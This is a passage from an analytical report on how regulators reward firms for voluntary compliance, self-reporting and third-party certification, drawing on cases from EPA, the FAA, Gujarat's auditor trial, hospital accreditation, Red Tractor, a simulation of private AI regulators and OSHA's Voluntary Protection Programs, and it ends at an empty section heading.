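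Demanding entry terms probably reduce membership, and agencies tend to impose them when they offer larger rewards. The word "paradox" is therefore too strong, because the comparisons don't show that a larger reward would reduce membership if the terms stayed the same. An agency could test this by inviting randomly chosen groups of firms to join on identical terms but with rewards of different sizes.

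A programme with few members can still matter if they produce much of the pollution. Only a small minority of the companies that EPA invited joined 33/50, but they accounted for more than half of the releases it targeted. Performance Track's members did not account for a similarly large share. They made up less than 0.1% of the roughly 700,000 US facilities with environmental permits, and five organisations, including Johnson & Johnson and the Postal Service, owned a quarter of the member facilities.

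## Rewarding firms that report their own violations

EPA's Audit Policy waives most or all of the punitive fine for firms that report their own violations. In return, EPA learns of violations that its inspectors might never have found. Performance Track instead rewarded plants for having a clean record, which gave managers who found a violation a reason to keep quiet about it.

### How the Audit Policy works

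The process has five steps:

1. The firm finds a violation, preferably through a regular audit or compliance system.
2. It tells EPA within 21 days. The clock starts when any employee or agent has reasonable grounds to believe that a violation may have occurred, even if the audit is still going on. The firm doesn't have to admit that it broke the law, only that it may have done so, as EPA (2021) explains.
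3. It corrects the violation, usually within 60 days of finding it, and repairs any harm.
4. It works out why the violation happened and takes steps to prevent another.
5. EPA waives all or most of the punitive part of the fine. If the firm acted in good faith, EPA also won't recommend criminal prosecution.

In *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, Stafford (2007) explains why EPA still collects whatever a self-reporting firm saved by breaking the law. Otherwise, a plant could profit by deliberately skipping its waste tests for several months and then reporting itself.

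EPA gives no relief for a violation if the same or a closely related one occurred at the plant in the past three years, or if it is part of a pattern at the owner's plants over the past five. It also excludes violations that caused serious harm, may have put public health or the environment in imminent danger, or broke a court order or settlement. The firm must also report the violation before a regulator would probably have found it anyway.

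About 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, and EPA refused relief under the exclusion for harm fewer than 12 times, according to the law firm Goldberg Segalla. Few of the violations may have been dangerous, or firms with dangerous ones may have stayed silent because they knew they would get no relief. The exclusion stops a firm from escaping punishment for serious harm, but it also removes the reward for reporting the violations that the public most needs to hear about.

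The policy also excludes violations that a firm finds through monitoring that the law already requires. For example, plants with permits to discharge into rivers must test their discharge, so violations found in those tests usually don't qualify. A reward would add nothing because the firm had to look for them anyway. EPA makes some exceptions for new owners, who can get relief if they disclose inherited violations before the first required test is due.

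### Why a firm might rather not look

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991) showed that leniency for firms that report their own violations can save a regulator work. Suppose a violation carries a fine of 100 and the regulator catches 10% of violators, so a violator pays 10 on average. If the regulator reduces the fine to 10 for firms that report themselves, violators still pay 10 on average, but the regulator no longer has to investigate the firms that report. Firms that dislike risk are also better off, because they can pay 10 for certain instead of risking a fine of 100.

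The Audit Policy is more generous than this because it can cut the punitive fine to zero. That could make firms less careful. Stafford cites Innes (1999), who showed that rewarding self-reports can reduce the care firms take to prevent harm.

Kaplow and Shavell's model also assumes that firms already know about their violations. In practice a firm often has to search for them, which Pfaff and Sanchirico's 2000 model takes into account. Searching creates evidence, as it did when Coors investigated its spilled beer. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) describes how that evidence can get out. A disgruntled employee may blow the whistle, an opponent in a lawsuit may obtain the documents, or somebody may mail them to EPA in an unmarked envelope. A firm may therefore prefer not to know whether the scrubber that cleans its smokestack's exhaust is working.

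Suppose there is a 20% chance that the scrubber is faulty. Repairing it would cost 20, and the fine for the violation is 100. If the firm doesn't check, it pays for the repair and the fine only if the regulator finds the fault. If it does check, it repairs any fault it finds, but its own records raise the chance of a fine for the past violation to 50%. Leaving aside the cost of the check itself, the firm's average costs are:

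| | Regulator would find 10% of faults | Regulator would find 25% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Firm doesn't check | 2.4 | 6 |
| Firm checks, with no relief for reporting | 14 | 14 |
| Firm checks and reports, and the regulator waives the fine | 4 | 4 |

If the firm is fined even for faults it reports, it is much better off not checking. Waiving the fine removes most of that deterrent, but when the regulator finds only 10% of faults, the firm still does better by not checking. It would have to pay to repair any fault it found, and it will probably never have to repair the faults it doesn't look for. The waiver works only if the regulator would find more than about 17% of faults on its own, or if the fine is larger. So a regulator that offers leniency still has to inspect, because firms accept leniency only when they fear being caught.

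By August 2001, 26 states had gone further than EPA by passing laws that kept firms' audit documents out of court, gave firms immunity for violations they disclosed, or did both. Guerrero and Innes compared pollution from industries in different states between 1989 and 2003. They found that confidentiality and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it. This fits the theory, since a firm with nearly complete immunity has little reason to prevent violations. However, states chose their own laws, so other differences between them could account for part of the result.

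### What firms report

EPA has cited the number of disclosures as a sign of success. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared the roughly 3,400 violations in 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999 with the violations that EPA had found through ordinary enforcement.

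Failures to file reports or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations, but only 17.0% of those EPA found itself. The fines EPA would have imposed without the policy were also lower in the disclosed cases.

Counting violations can give a few companies a lot of weight. An EPA newsletter described 600 violations at 314 facilities. Of these, 511 were failures by GTE, a telephone company, to tell the authorities that some of its sites held batteries containing sulphuric acid. The other 89 were missing plans for preventing diesel spills. Ten more telecommunications companies then disclosed 1,300 violations, again mostly failures to report. If Pfaff and Sanchirico's data include all 1,900, more than half of their disclosed violations come from this one group of cases.

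But a comparison of companies shows the same pattern. *Corporate self policing and the environment* compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 randomly chosen companies that regulators had caught breaking environmental law. Companies were more likely to use the policy for breaches of reporting rules than for emissions or permit violations, which are more serious. Large companies were also more likely to use it than small ones.

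Most of these disclosures probably prevented little pollution, though a missing report can matter. Firefighters need to know if a burning building contains acid, and Pfaff and Sanchirico acknowledge that an unreported store of a dangerous chemical can be worse than a slow leak of a fairly harmless one.

The terms of the policy explain much of the shortage of serious disclosures. A company that put off buying a $1 million filter has to pay back what it saved by the delay, so relief from the punitive fine may reduce its bill only slightly. Forgetting to file a form saves a company almost nothing, so relief can cancel nearly the whole bill. The policy also excludes violations found through required monitoring, which removes many cases of excess pollution. The shortage is therefore weak evidence that firms were hiding serious violations, though some may have been. Pfaff and Sanchirico also suggest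 that firms may report minor violations as "red herrings", to discourage inspections or distract regulators from larger problems.

### Whether plants that reported became cleaner

Even a trivial disclosure could be useful if it shows that a firm has started to check itself properly. To get the full waiver, a firm must have a systematic way of finding violations, and a good audit should also uncover leaking tanks and neglected equipment. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) tested whether plants that disclosed violations later had fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks.

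The study covered plants regulated under the Clean Air Act. It matched each plant that disclosed violations with plants in the same industry that had not, but that had exactly the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. The sample included 19,986 plants, of which 688 had disclosed. The study followed each plant from two years before the disclosure to five years after it, and compared changes over time within each plant. Only some of the plants had to report toxic releases, so the results for releases come from a smaller group.

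Accidental releases fell by 20% at plants that disclosed, relative to the matched plants. That was about 0.35 fewer releases a year, from an average of 1.7 beforehand. Inspections fell by 17%. But when Toffel and Short separated the plants by compliance record, they found clear effects only among those with no violations or enforcement actions in the year of disclosure or the two years before:

| Change after disclosure, relative to similar plants | Clean record | Poor record |
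|---|---|---|
| Accidental releases | 23% fewer | 7% fewer, not statistically significant |
| Inspections | 23% fewer | No significant change |

The evidence that plants with poor records improved less is only suggestive. The difference between the two groups in accidental releases was statistically significant only at the 10% level, though the difference in inspections was clearer.

Toffel and Short did not match plants on their earlier releases, so some plants might have disclosed after an unusually bad year and then improved by luck. They tested for this by comparing how releases had changed over the previous two years, and found no significant difference between plants that were about to disclose and the others. That is reassuring, but it can't rule out another cause that coincided with the disclosure, such as a new manager who takes safety seriously and both starts an audit and replaces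 the old tanks.

Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), the published version of the study, reaches a more favourable conclusion. According to its abstract, firms that disclosed violations improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, which suggests that the lighter enforcement they received was "warranted". The abstract does not limit this finding to plants with clean records, but the average could improve even if firms with poor records improved little or not at all, as the 2008 results show.

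An earlier draft, *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007), also found that regulators recorded fewer violations at plants that had disclosed violations themselves. That is weaker evidence of improvement than the fall in accidental releases, because inspectors visited those plants less often and may have treated them more leniently. But the release figures depend on the plants' own reports.

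EPA had not promised fewer inspections in return for disclosure, and its staff disagreed about what a disclosure meant. A former EPA attorney told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat a disclosure as a "red flag". One inspector said she would be less suspicious of a firm that disclosed, but another said he would be more suspicious.

Stafford studied plants that handle hazardous waste and also found that regulators were less likely to inspect those that had disclosed violations. But disclosing reduced inspections less for plants with good records than for plants with poor ones, the opposite of Toffel and Short's result. Regulators may treat disclosures differently under the two laws, or plants with good records may already have faced so few hazardous waste inspections that there were few left to cut.

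The difference affects whether firms could exploit the reward. If disclosure mainly helps plants with poor records, a dangerous plant could report a missing form and escape some of the attention it deserves. Stafford's results suggest that this is possible. If regulators cut inspections only at plants with clean records, as Toffel and Short found, a dangerous plant would gain nothing by doing this.

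Audits may also have less effect in the long run than these studies suggest. *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-term Compliance* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2011) found that auditing by Michigan manufacturers had no significant long-run effect on either their compliance or their chance of being inspected. Plants with poor compliance records were also less likely to carry out audits. The study covered auditing rather than disclosure, so it doesn't directly contradict Toffel and Short, but it gives reason to doubt that a firm that audits itself will keep improving.

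### Why disclosure depends on inspections

If the theory is right, firms should disclose more when they expect an inspector to visit. An earlier study by Toffel and Short, cited in their 2007 draft, found that plants were indeed more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them, or included them in a campaign to encourage disclosure. In one of these campaigns, EPA wrote to a group of steel mills and invited them to report violations "before EPA and authorized states begin increased inspections of minimills". Stafford likewise found that plants facing frequent inspections were more likely to disclose.

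*Corporate self policing and the environment* reached the opposite conclusion. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the Audit Policy, and suggested that agencies can do relatively little to encourage firms to police themselves. But its comparison group consisted of 551 companies that regulators had already caught breaking the law. Because regulators often catch violators through inspections, these companies had probably been inspected more than a typical company. Inspections could therefore have prompted other companies to disclose violations even if those companies were inspected only as often as the comparison group.

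Measuring inspections across a whole industry or region avoids some of this problem. Toffel and Short cite Stretesky and Gabriel (2005), who also compared companies that disclosed with companies that regulators had caught, but looked at Clean Air Act violations. Companies in heavily inspected industries and regions were more likely to disclose.

Most of the evidence therefore supports the theory. This means self-reporting saves a regulator less work than it first appears to. An agency may be able to inspect a firm less often once the firm has reported itself. But if the agency cuts inspections across a whole industry because so many firms are reporting, firms may stop reporting.

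### Protected reporting in aviation

Accidents are rare in aviation, so regulators and airlines want to learn about small mistakes before one leads to a crash. Often only the person who made a mistake knows about it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, therefore runs a programme that lets employees report their own safety violations without fear of reprisal. A committee decides whether to accept each report and can recommend a remedy.

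The FAA runs a separate programme for airlines, which can avoid a penalty if they disclose a violation and develop a comprehensive solution. The FAA argues that disclosure programmes reveal problems it could not easily learn about otherwise. But Southwest Airlines' use of this programme in 2007 shows how a disclosure can protect a firm while the danger continues.

The violation concerned cracks in the bodies of Boeing 737s. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines 737 lost a large part of its hull at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later required airlines to inspect older 737s for cracks every 4,500 flights once a plane had made 35,000. The Transportation Department's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General, describes what happened next in *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008).

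On 14 March 2007, Southwest discovered that it had missed these inspections on 46 planes. The next day, it told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline. Airlines must ground planes that don't comply with such a requirement, but the inspector did not order Southwest to ground them. He encouraged the airline to use the disclosure programme instead, and the FAA accepted its disclosure on 19 March.

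Southwest stated in its formal disclosure that it was now complying, which would have required it to have inspected or grounded every affected plane. But it kept flying them. The planes made 1,451 flights carrying about 145,000 passengers in the eight days after Southwest first notified the FAA. Several landed more than once at airports where Southwest could have inspected them. When it did inspect the planes, it found cracks in five. The auditors estimated that the planes had flown in violation for up to nine months in total and had carried 6 million passengers.

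### Why the safeguards failed

The FAA's rules already required a comprehensive solution, but nobody made sure Southwest had one. The airline violated four safety directives a total of eight times between December 2006 and the auditors' review in 2008, and the FAA repeatedly accepted its disclosures. EPA's exclusion for repeat violations is meant to prevent this kind of abuse, but such a rule works only if officials check a firm's history and are willing to refuse relief.

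At Southwest, a single FAA inspector could accept a disclosure and close the case. His manager did not know how serious the violation was, because the programme didn't require a manager to review the report. The Southwest employee who ran the airline's side of the programme had previously worked for the same inspector at the FAA, and had moved between the two jobs in two weeks.

Ordinary inspections were not catching the problem either. The FAA had not reviewed Southwest's system for complying with safety directives since 1999, and its inspectors had not completed 21 key inspections in at least five years. The FAA was therefore relying on Southwest's own disclosures while doing little to check its compliance.

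Two FAA inspectors eventually exposed the case. One of them had been raising concerns about Southwest's compliance since 2003. After he spoke up, someone filed an anonymous complaint against him, and the FAA took him off oversight work for five months while it investigated the complaint, which it never substantiated. The inspector who had let the planes keep flying was transferred to another office but never completely lost his oversight duties. The FAA's own reviews had found him complicit by April 2007, but the agency took no enforcement action against Southwest until November. It later proposed a fine of more than $10 million.

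The auditors found the same weak controls throughout the disclosure programme and concluded that the FAA could not be sure the problem was limited to Southwest. A later audit also found problems in the programme for employees. According to AIN's *FAA industry safety program needs work, DOT says* (2009), the auditors called this second programme a "potentially valuable safety tool" but found that poor guidance had allowed inconsistent use and potential abuse.

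After the Southwest case, the auditors recommended that a second official review each disclosure before the FAA accepts or closes it. They also recommended that inspectors verify that the airline has fixed the underlying cause and, before accepting another report of the same violation, check whether it carried out the fix it promised last time. The FAA agreed to these changes, and to a waiting period before former inspectors can represent an airline they used to inspect. But it rejected a proposal to rotate supervisory inspectors between airlines, which the auditors considered fundamental to better oversight.

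## Deciding who checks the claims

Southwest kept flying uninspected planes partly because the FAA took the airline's word that it was complying. The checker can be the firm itself, an auditor the firm hires, an auditor someone else assigns and pays, or the regulator's staff. Each checker has different reasons to be lenient or strict.

| Checker | Reasons to pass a bad firm | Reasons to fail it |
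|---|---|---|
| The firm itself | It gets the reward | It may want to fix a fault before an accident happens |
| An auditor the firm hires | The firm could hire somebody else next year | The auditor could lose its licence or good name |
| An auditor assigned and paid from a common fund | A bribe, or the money saved by skipping the work | The fee is the same either way, and a false report could cost it future work |
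| The regulator | Friendly relations with the firm, or pressure to recruit members | The public will blame the regulator for an accident |

The threat of losing a licence may not keep a hired auditor honest. Suppose an auditor has 15 clients and earns a profit of 1 a year from each. If one client deserves to fail and would leave if it did, an honest report costs the auditor 1, while a false one puts all 15 at risk. The auditor then has a financial reason to be honest if the regulator has more than a one in 15 chance of catching the lie. But if all 15 clients deserve to fail and would leave, honesty costs the auditor as much as losing the licence would. So the threat is weakest in industries where violations are most common.

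### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on auditors comes from a randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The audits were compulsory, but the auditors faced the same conflict of interest as any certifier hired by the firm it checks.

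From 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire an auditor to visit three times a year and measure their pollution. No auditor could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors that filed false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

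The trial covered 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund.
- They sent independent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, they paid auditors for accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

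Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from the rules and not from a more honest set of auditors.

Advance notice of audits can't explain why false passes fell so much under the new system, because plants under both systems knew their audit dates. They didn't know when the engineers would come, so a plant could have run its filters for the auditor and switched them off afterwards, which would make an honest reading look false.

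Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the old system, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an honest report put these plants at the greatest risk. In a reward scheme, an honest audit will likewise change a firm's behaviour only if the firm loses something by failing it.

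The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Testing every combination would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of only about 30 each. The researchers argue that the changes depend on each other. Higher pay without repeat measurements would let an auditor keep the extra money and take a bribe as well. Repeat measurements would have less effect if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. The researchers also found signs that paying for accuracy helped by itself, but this evidence did not come from random assignment.

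An agency that copies only the cheapest part can't count on the same results. The whole package was not very expensive, though. The auditors' fees rose by about 21,000 rupees ($420) per plant a year, on top of the cost of the repeat measurements. The researchers raised the money for the trial, but a government would have to fund the package through taxes or a levy on the plants.

### Hospitals that choose their inspector

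US hospitals can use a private certificate in place of a government inspection. To receive payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, a hospital must meet federal health and safety conditions. It can let a state agency survey it or pay a private accreditor approved by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. If the accreditor passes the hospital, CMS treats it as meeting the conditions. About three-quarters of hospitals choose private accreditation, and most of them use The Joint Commission.

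*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had surveyed. It used records of 4.2 million Medicare admissions in 2014 and adjusted for patients' illnesses and for hospitals' size, region and type.

| Outcome within 30 days | Accredited | State-surveyed |
|---|---|---|
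| Deaths, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% |

Only the difference in medical readmissions was statistically significant. Patients rated the accredited hospitals slightly lower, at 3.2 stars out of five compared with 3.4.

Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality, which is a little stronger than their numbers support. The gap in deaths among medical patients had a p-value of 0.03, which would usually count as significant, but the researchers had set a stricter threshold of 0.0125 because they were testing four outcomes. If the gap is real, it would be a worthwhile reduction of about four deaths per 1,000 medical patients.

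But accreditation may not have caused any gap, because the two groups of hospitals were very different. Among state-surveyed hospitals, 93% had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 34% of those accredited by The Joint Commission. Billing records also leave out much of what determines whether a patient survives. Lam and colleagues expected selection to make accreditation look better, since hospitals with more money are probably more likely to seek it.

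The study also had no group of hospitals that nobody inspected, so its results could mean that private accreditors and state inspectors are about equally useful, or that neither makes much difference. If a government's aim is only to save its inspectors' time, similar outcomes are good news.

Supporters of accreditation point to a larger body of research. In a column for the American College of Surgeons, Pellegrini (2019) responded to the study with a count of 170 published statistical analyses, 79% of which favoured accreditation or certification. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 15 studies that reported better clinical outcomes and five that found no benefit. Such counts weight small, weak studies the same as large ones. As Lam and colleagues point out, much of the research on hospital accreditation measures procedures that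 The Joint Commission emphasises, and hospitals could improve those without helping patients.

A study of unannounced visits is a fairer test because hospitals can't choose the date. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (2018), Barnett, Olenski and Jena examined admissions at 1,984 hospitals from three weeks before a Joint Commission visit to three weeks after. Patients admitted during the week of the visit were less likely to die, but mortality then returned to its earlier level, as Lam and colleagues report. Hospitals apparently took more care only while the inspectors were there.

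CMS has long checked accreditors by having state agencies resurvey a sample of accredited facilities within 60 days, then calculating a "rate of disparity". In the federal regulation's worked example, which CustomsMobile reproduces, state agencies survey 200 facilities and find serious violations at 60. The accreditor had found comparable problems at only 22 of those 60, so the rate is (60 − 22) ÷ 200, or 19%. But the accreditor missed 38 of the 60 violators, or 63%. An agency that judges certifiers should use the share of violators missed, because a certifier that passes every facility will have a low rate of disparity if most facilities have no serious violations.

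### Farm assurance in England

Red Tractor is a British scheme that certifies farms for food safety, animal welfare and some environmental practices. Independent certification bodies inspect its members every 12 or 18 months. The Food Standards Agency, which regulates food safety, inspects compliant members less often, according to its *Earned Recognition* page.

The Environment Agency, which enforces pollution law in England, considered offering members similar relief and decided against it. In 2020, after analysing the years 2014 to 2019, it concluded that "Red Tractor membership is not currently an indicator of good environmental performance". Among the farms it inspected, 26% of members were breaking environmental rules, compared with 19% of other farms, according to Farmers Weekly's *Red Tractor hits back after pollution claims*. Members were also responsible for 62% of the most serious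 pollution incidents.

Kevin Austin, the agency's head of agriculture, later objected to a newspaper's account of these findings. In a letter that Red Tractor (2023) published, he wrote that members appeared to have fewer incidents than expected for their types of farm. This is compatible with the other figures, since slurry, the liquid manure that dairy farms store in large amounts, caused more incidents than any other pollutant, and 97.5% of dairy farms belonged to Red Tractor in 2023.

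Controlling for farm type, as Austin did, is the right way to judge whether the scheme makes farms cleaner. But an agency deciding where to send inspectors needs to know which farms pollute. If it exempted Red Tractor's members, it would exempt nearly every dairy farm, and membership could hardly help it tell clean dairy farms from polluting ones. Relief for only the members that grow fruit and vegetables might have been easier to defend, since the agency noted their relatively good environmental record.

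In October 2025 the UK's advertising regulator, the ASA, ruled that a Red Tractor television advert was misleading. The advert claimed that food was "farmed with care" and that "all our standards are met". Red Tractor said farms typically met 98% of its standards when inspectors visited. But the Environment Agency found that about half of the member farms it inspected between 2014 and 2024 did not fully comply with pollution rules.

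The two figures conflict less than they seem to. The agency deliberately inspected riskier farms and enforced the law, while Red Tractor's inspectors checked the scheme's own standards. The 98% is also a share of standards, not farms. Red Tractor has about 180 standards, so a farm that met 98% of them would still fail three or four. It must correct these failures, usually within 28 days, to stay certified.

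The ASA ruled only that Red Tractor lacked the evidence to support its advert and did not try to measure the scheme's effect on pollution. Red Tractor (2025) replied that the complaint rested on a misreading of the agency's data.

The ruling also showed that Red Tractor had little way of learning when its inspectors had passed a polluting farm. Data-protection rules generally stopped the Environment Agency from naming farms that had failed its inspections unless a case had gone through court. Members had to report any prosecution to their certification body, but these bodies did not pass this on to Red Tractor. The Food Standards Agency has a better arrangement, in which enforcement authorities themselves check a sample of members and are supposed to tell the agency whenever they withdraw a farm's inspection relief.

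### When certifiers compete

Competition can make certifiers cheaper and better, but also more lenient. If firms choose their certifier and mainly want to pass, a strict certifier loses clients to an easier one. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

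A certifier may stay strict if its clients' customers care about quality, because those customers won't value a certificate that any firm can get. A government reward weakens this incentive. If every approved certificate earns the same regulatory relief, a firm that wants only the relief has no reason to pay for a stricter certificate.

CMS (2026) has found problems of this kind among hospital accreditors. Some sold consulting to the facilities they inspected, often just before the inspection, and some warned facilities of the date of a visit. Some facilities kept their accreditation after CMS had expelled them from its programmes over safety. This is what one would expect from accreditors that need to please their clients, though it doesn't prove that competition was the cause.

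Patient outcomes don't show which hospital accreditors are lenient. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compared hospitals accredited by The Joint Commission with those accredited by a rival, DNV, and found a statistically significant difference in only one of 24 outcomes, about what chance alone would produce. The two accreditors may be equally good or equally lenient.

A new CMS rule limits the consulting that accreditors can sell. It takes effect on 16 June 2027, according to ASHE, the professional society for hospital engineers. CMS will also watch accreditors' inspectors at work and require accreditors that score badly to publish an improvement plan. CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) describes a pilot of this method in which observers replaced the second survey by a state agency. Observation can show whether inspectors know how to do their job, but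 they will probably be more careful while CMS is watching. Gujarat's unannounced repeat measurements had the advantage of testing work that the auditor had already finished.

### Paying private regulators of AI

Some researchers have proposed a market of private regulators for AI, much like the independent verification organisations in recent bills. The government would set safety targets, license the regulators and require AI companies to use one. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used a simulation in *Both eyes open* to study how the government should pay these regulators.

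In the model, AI companies race to bring out a new system. In the main example, a company that skips safety work is 1.5 times as fast, but has a 60% chance of a disaster that makes it lose the prize. Each regulator chooses to be careful or careless. A careful one spends 1 more and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a careless one catches nobody. Companies see how careful their regulator is before they decide whether to be safe. Over time, regulators and companies copy their most successful peers.

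Bova and colleagues compared two ways of paying. A "bounty" pays the regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" incentive always pays the regulator, but the government takes the money back if it finds that the regulator missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, the regulator's average profit is:

| How companies behave | Bounty: careful regulator | Bounty: careless regulator | Vigilant: careful regulator | Vigilant: careless regulator |
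|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Being careful is profitable for a regulator only under the vigilant incentive, and only when companies respond to that care. A bounty fails because companies behave safely when the regulator is careful, which leaves it no one to catch. A bounty above about 1.67 would make careful work profitable if companies were always unsafe, but not once they reacted.

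With bounties, companies in the simulation behaved as if there were no regulators. Vigilant incentives made many regulators careful and reduced unsafe behaviour, but did not end it. When every company is safe, a careless regulator earns 1.2 and a careful one 0.2, so regulators become complacent and some companies start taking risks again. The accuracy pay in Gujarat avoids this problem because an auditor can earn it by correctly reporting that a plant is clean.

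Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government that regulates companies directly and detects violations equally well. The government prevented more unsafe behaviour, but it also slowed companies down when the risk was low enough that society would prefer speed. They concluded that the market strikes a better balance when nobody knows how large the risk is. This result depends on the assumption that the government never relaxes its checks, even where they do more harm than good. They also found that excessive regulation is a smaller concern if a disaster would hurt people outside the industry, so the market's advantage matters less in that case.

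The model doesn't test whether competition makes certifiers lenient, because it matches companies with regulators instead of letting companies choose. It also leaves out bribery, and it includes 50 AI companies that learn by imitation, though only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models.

The most demanding assumption is that the government always discovers when a careless regulator has missed an unsafe company. If it discovers only a fraction q of these failures, a careless regulator keeps an average of 1.2 × (1 − q), while a careful one still earns 0.2, so careful work earns more only if q is above 83%. If the government checked just 20% of cases, as in Gujarat, it would have to pay regulators more than five times the extra cost of careful work, or fine them for failures as well as taking back the payment.

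## Monitoring members and removing those that fall short

A firm that deserves its reward when it joins may not deserve it five years later, after a change of managers or a long period without an inspection. GAO reported in 2009 on how OSHA handles this problem in its Voluntary Protection Programs, and the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) examined many of the same issues.

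### How OSHA admits and checks members

For an ordinary factory or warehouse, OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026) sets out this process:

1. The site applies. Its management system must have worked for at least a year, and it can't have an open OSHA investigation or an upheld wilful violation from the past five years. If the workers have a union, the union must support the application or at least not oppose it.
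2. A team of at least two people visits. They recalculate the site's injury rates, walk through the plant, and interview workers in private. The team chooses whom to interview.
3. The site corrects any violations the team finds, within 90 days.
4. The head of OSHA decides whether to admit it.
5. Every February, the site sends OSHA its injury rates and an evaluation of its own management system.
6. OSHA visits again after 30 to 42 months, and then at least every five years.

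Members are exempt from routine inspections. OSHA's inspectors can't use what the visiting team learns unless the site refuses to correct a hazard and the head of OSHA approves enforcement. This restriction gives managers a reason to be open with the team.

Two rules make the injury-rate test easier to pass. First, a site's three-year average only has to be below its industry's average from any one of the three latest years, so in an industry that is getting safer, the site can compare itself with the oldest and highest figure. Second, small sites can drop the worst of their last four years. Suppose a plant with 100 workers has a true rate of 2.5 injuries per 100 workers a year, exactly its industry's average. Dropping its worst year would lower its measured rate to about 1.9, on average, so many ordinary small plants could pass this part of the review. In 2008, 39% of members had fewer than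 100 workers.

### The claim that members have half the injuries

OSHA's *Annual Evaluation of Calendar Year 2024 Injury and Illness Rates* puts members' total injury rate 53% below their industries' averages, and their rate of injuries that led to time off, restricted work or a job transfer 59% below. These figures cover 1,006 sites with more than 308,000 workers, and exclude construction and mobile workforces, which OSHA reports separately. OSHA estimates that the 1,006 sites "avoided" 3,605 injuries that year.

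That estimate counts the whole gap between members' injury rates and those of their industries as injuries avoided, although sites need a low rate to join. The average also leaves out the sites, possibly many, that have quit the programme. The 2024 figures cover 1,056 sites under federal OSHA, including construction, compared with 1,834 active members in fiscal 2012.

In 2009, GAO found that OSHA had never compared members with similar sites outside the programme. OSHA had tried to measure the programme's effect once, by hiring the polling company Gallup to send a questionnaire to all 834 federal members. Only 34% completed it, and nobody checked the injury figures those members gave. Gallup surveyed only members and did not account for other possible causes of a change in injuries. Two-thirds of its report was about mentoring and outreach. GAO concluded that the findings were unreliable.

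OSHA officials acknowledged the study's limits but had no plans for another because they were content to rely on members' low injury rates. Under the 2026 manual, OSHA's national office is still supposed to review members' injury statistics each year "to determine program impact".

### Errors in the injury figures

Both audits also found that the rates were unreliable. GAO took a random sample of 184 members and tried to compare the rates they had reported with the rates OSHA's reviewers had noted for the same period. It could do this for only 57% of them, and the rates differed at 35% of those. One site had reported no injuries when its rate was 1.7. GAO did not say how many of the errors made sites look safer, so the errors don't show that the average was too low. But in almost 80% of cases, OSHA's regional staff had not obtained the approval they needed to see workers' medical records,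 so they couldn't check the rates properly.

By the time of the second audit, OSHA was telling Congress that members' injury rates were 52% below average. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General checked the national file behind that claim, using a sample that was not meant to be representative. At 38 of 63 sites, the rate in the file differed by at least 50% from the rate in the reviewers' report. The file did not match the sites' own annual reports in 55 of 69 cases, even though OSHA had compiled it from those reports. Many of the errors therefore probably arose inside OSHA and were not attempts by members to hide injuries. Officials said some of the differences were due to timing.

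Members now enter their figures through an online portal, and OSHA says it confirms that the data are correct. The portal should prevent copying errors, but it can't stop a site from leaving injuries out. In 2024, 479 of the 1,006 sites reported no recordable injuries. Many of these zeros could be genuine, since a site with 50 workers and a rate of 1 injury per 100 workers a year would have no injuries in about 60% of years. OSHA could estimate how many are genuine by checking medical records at a random sample of those sites.

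### Members with high injury rates

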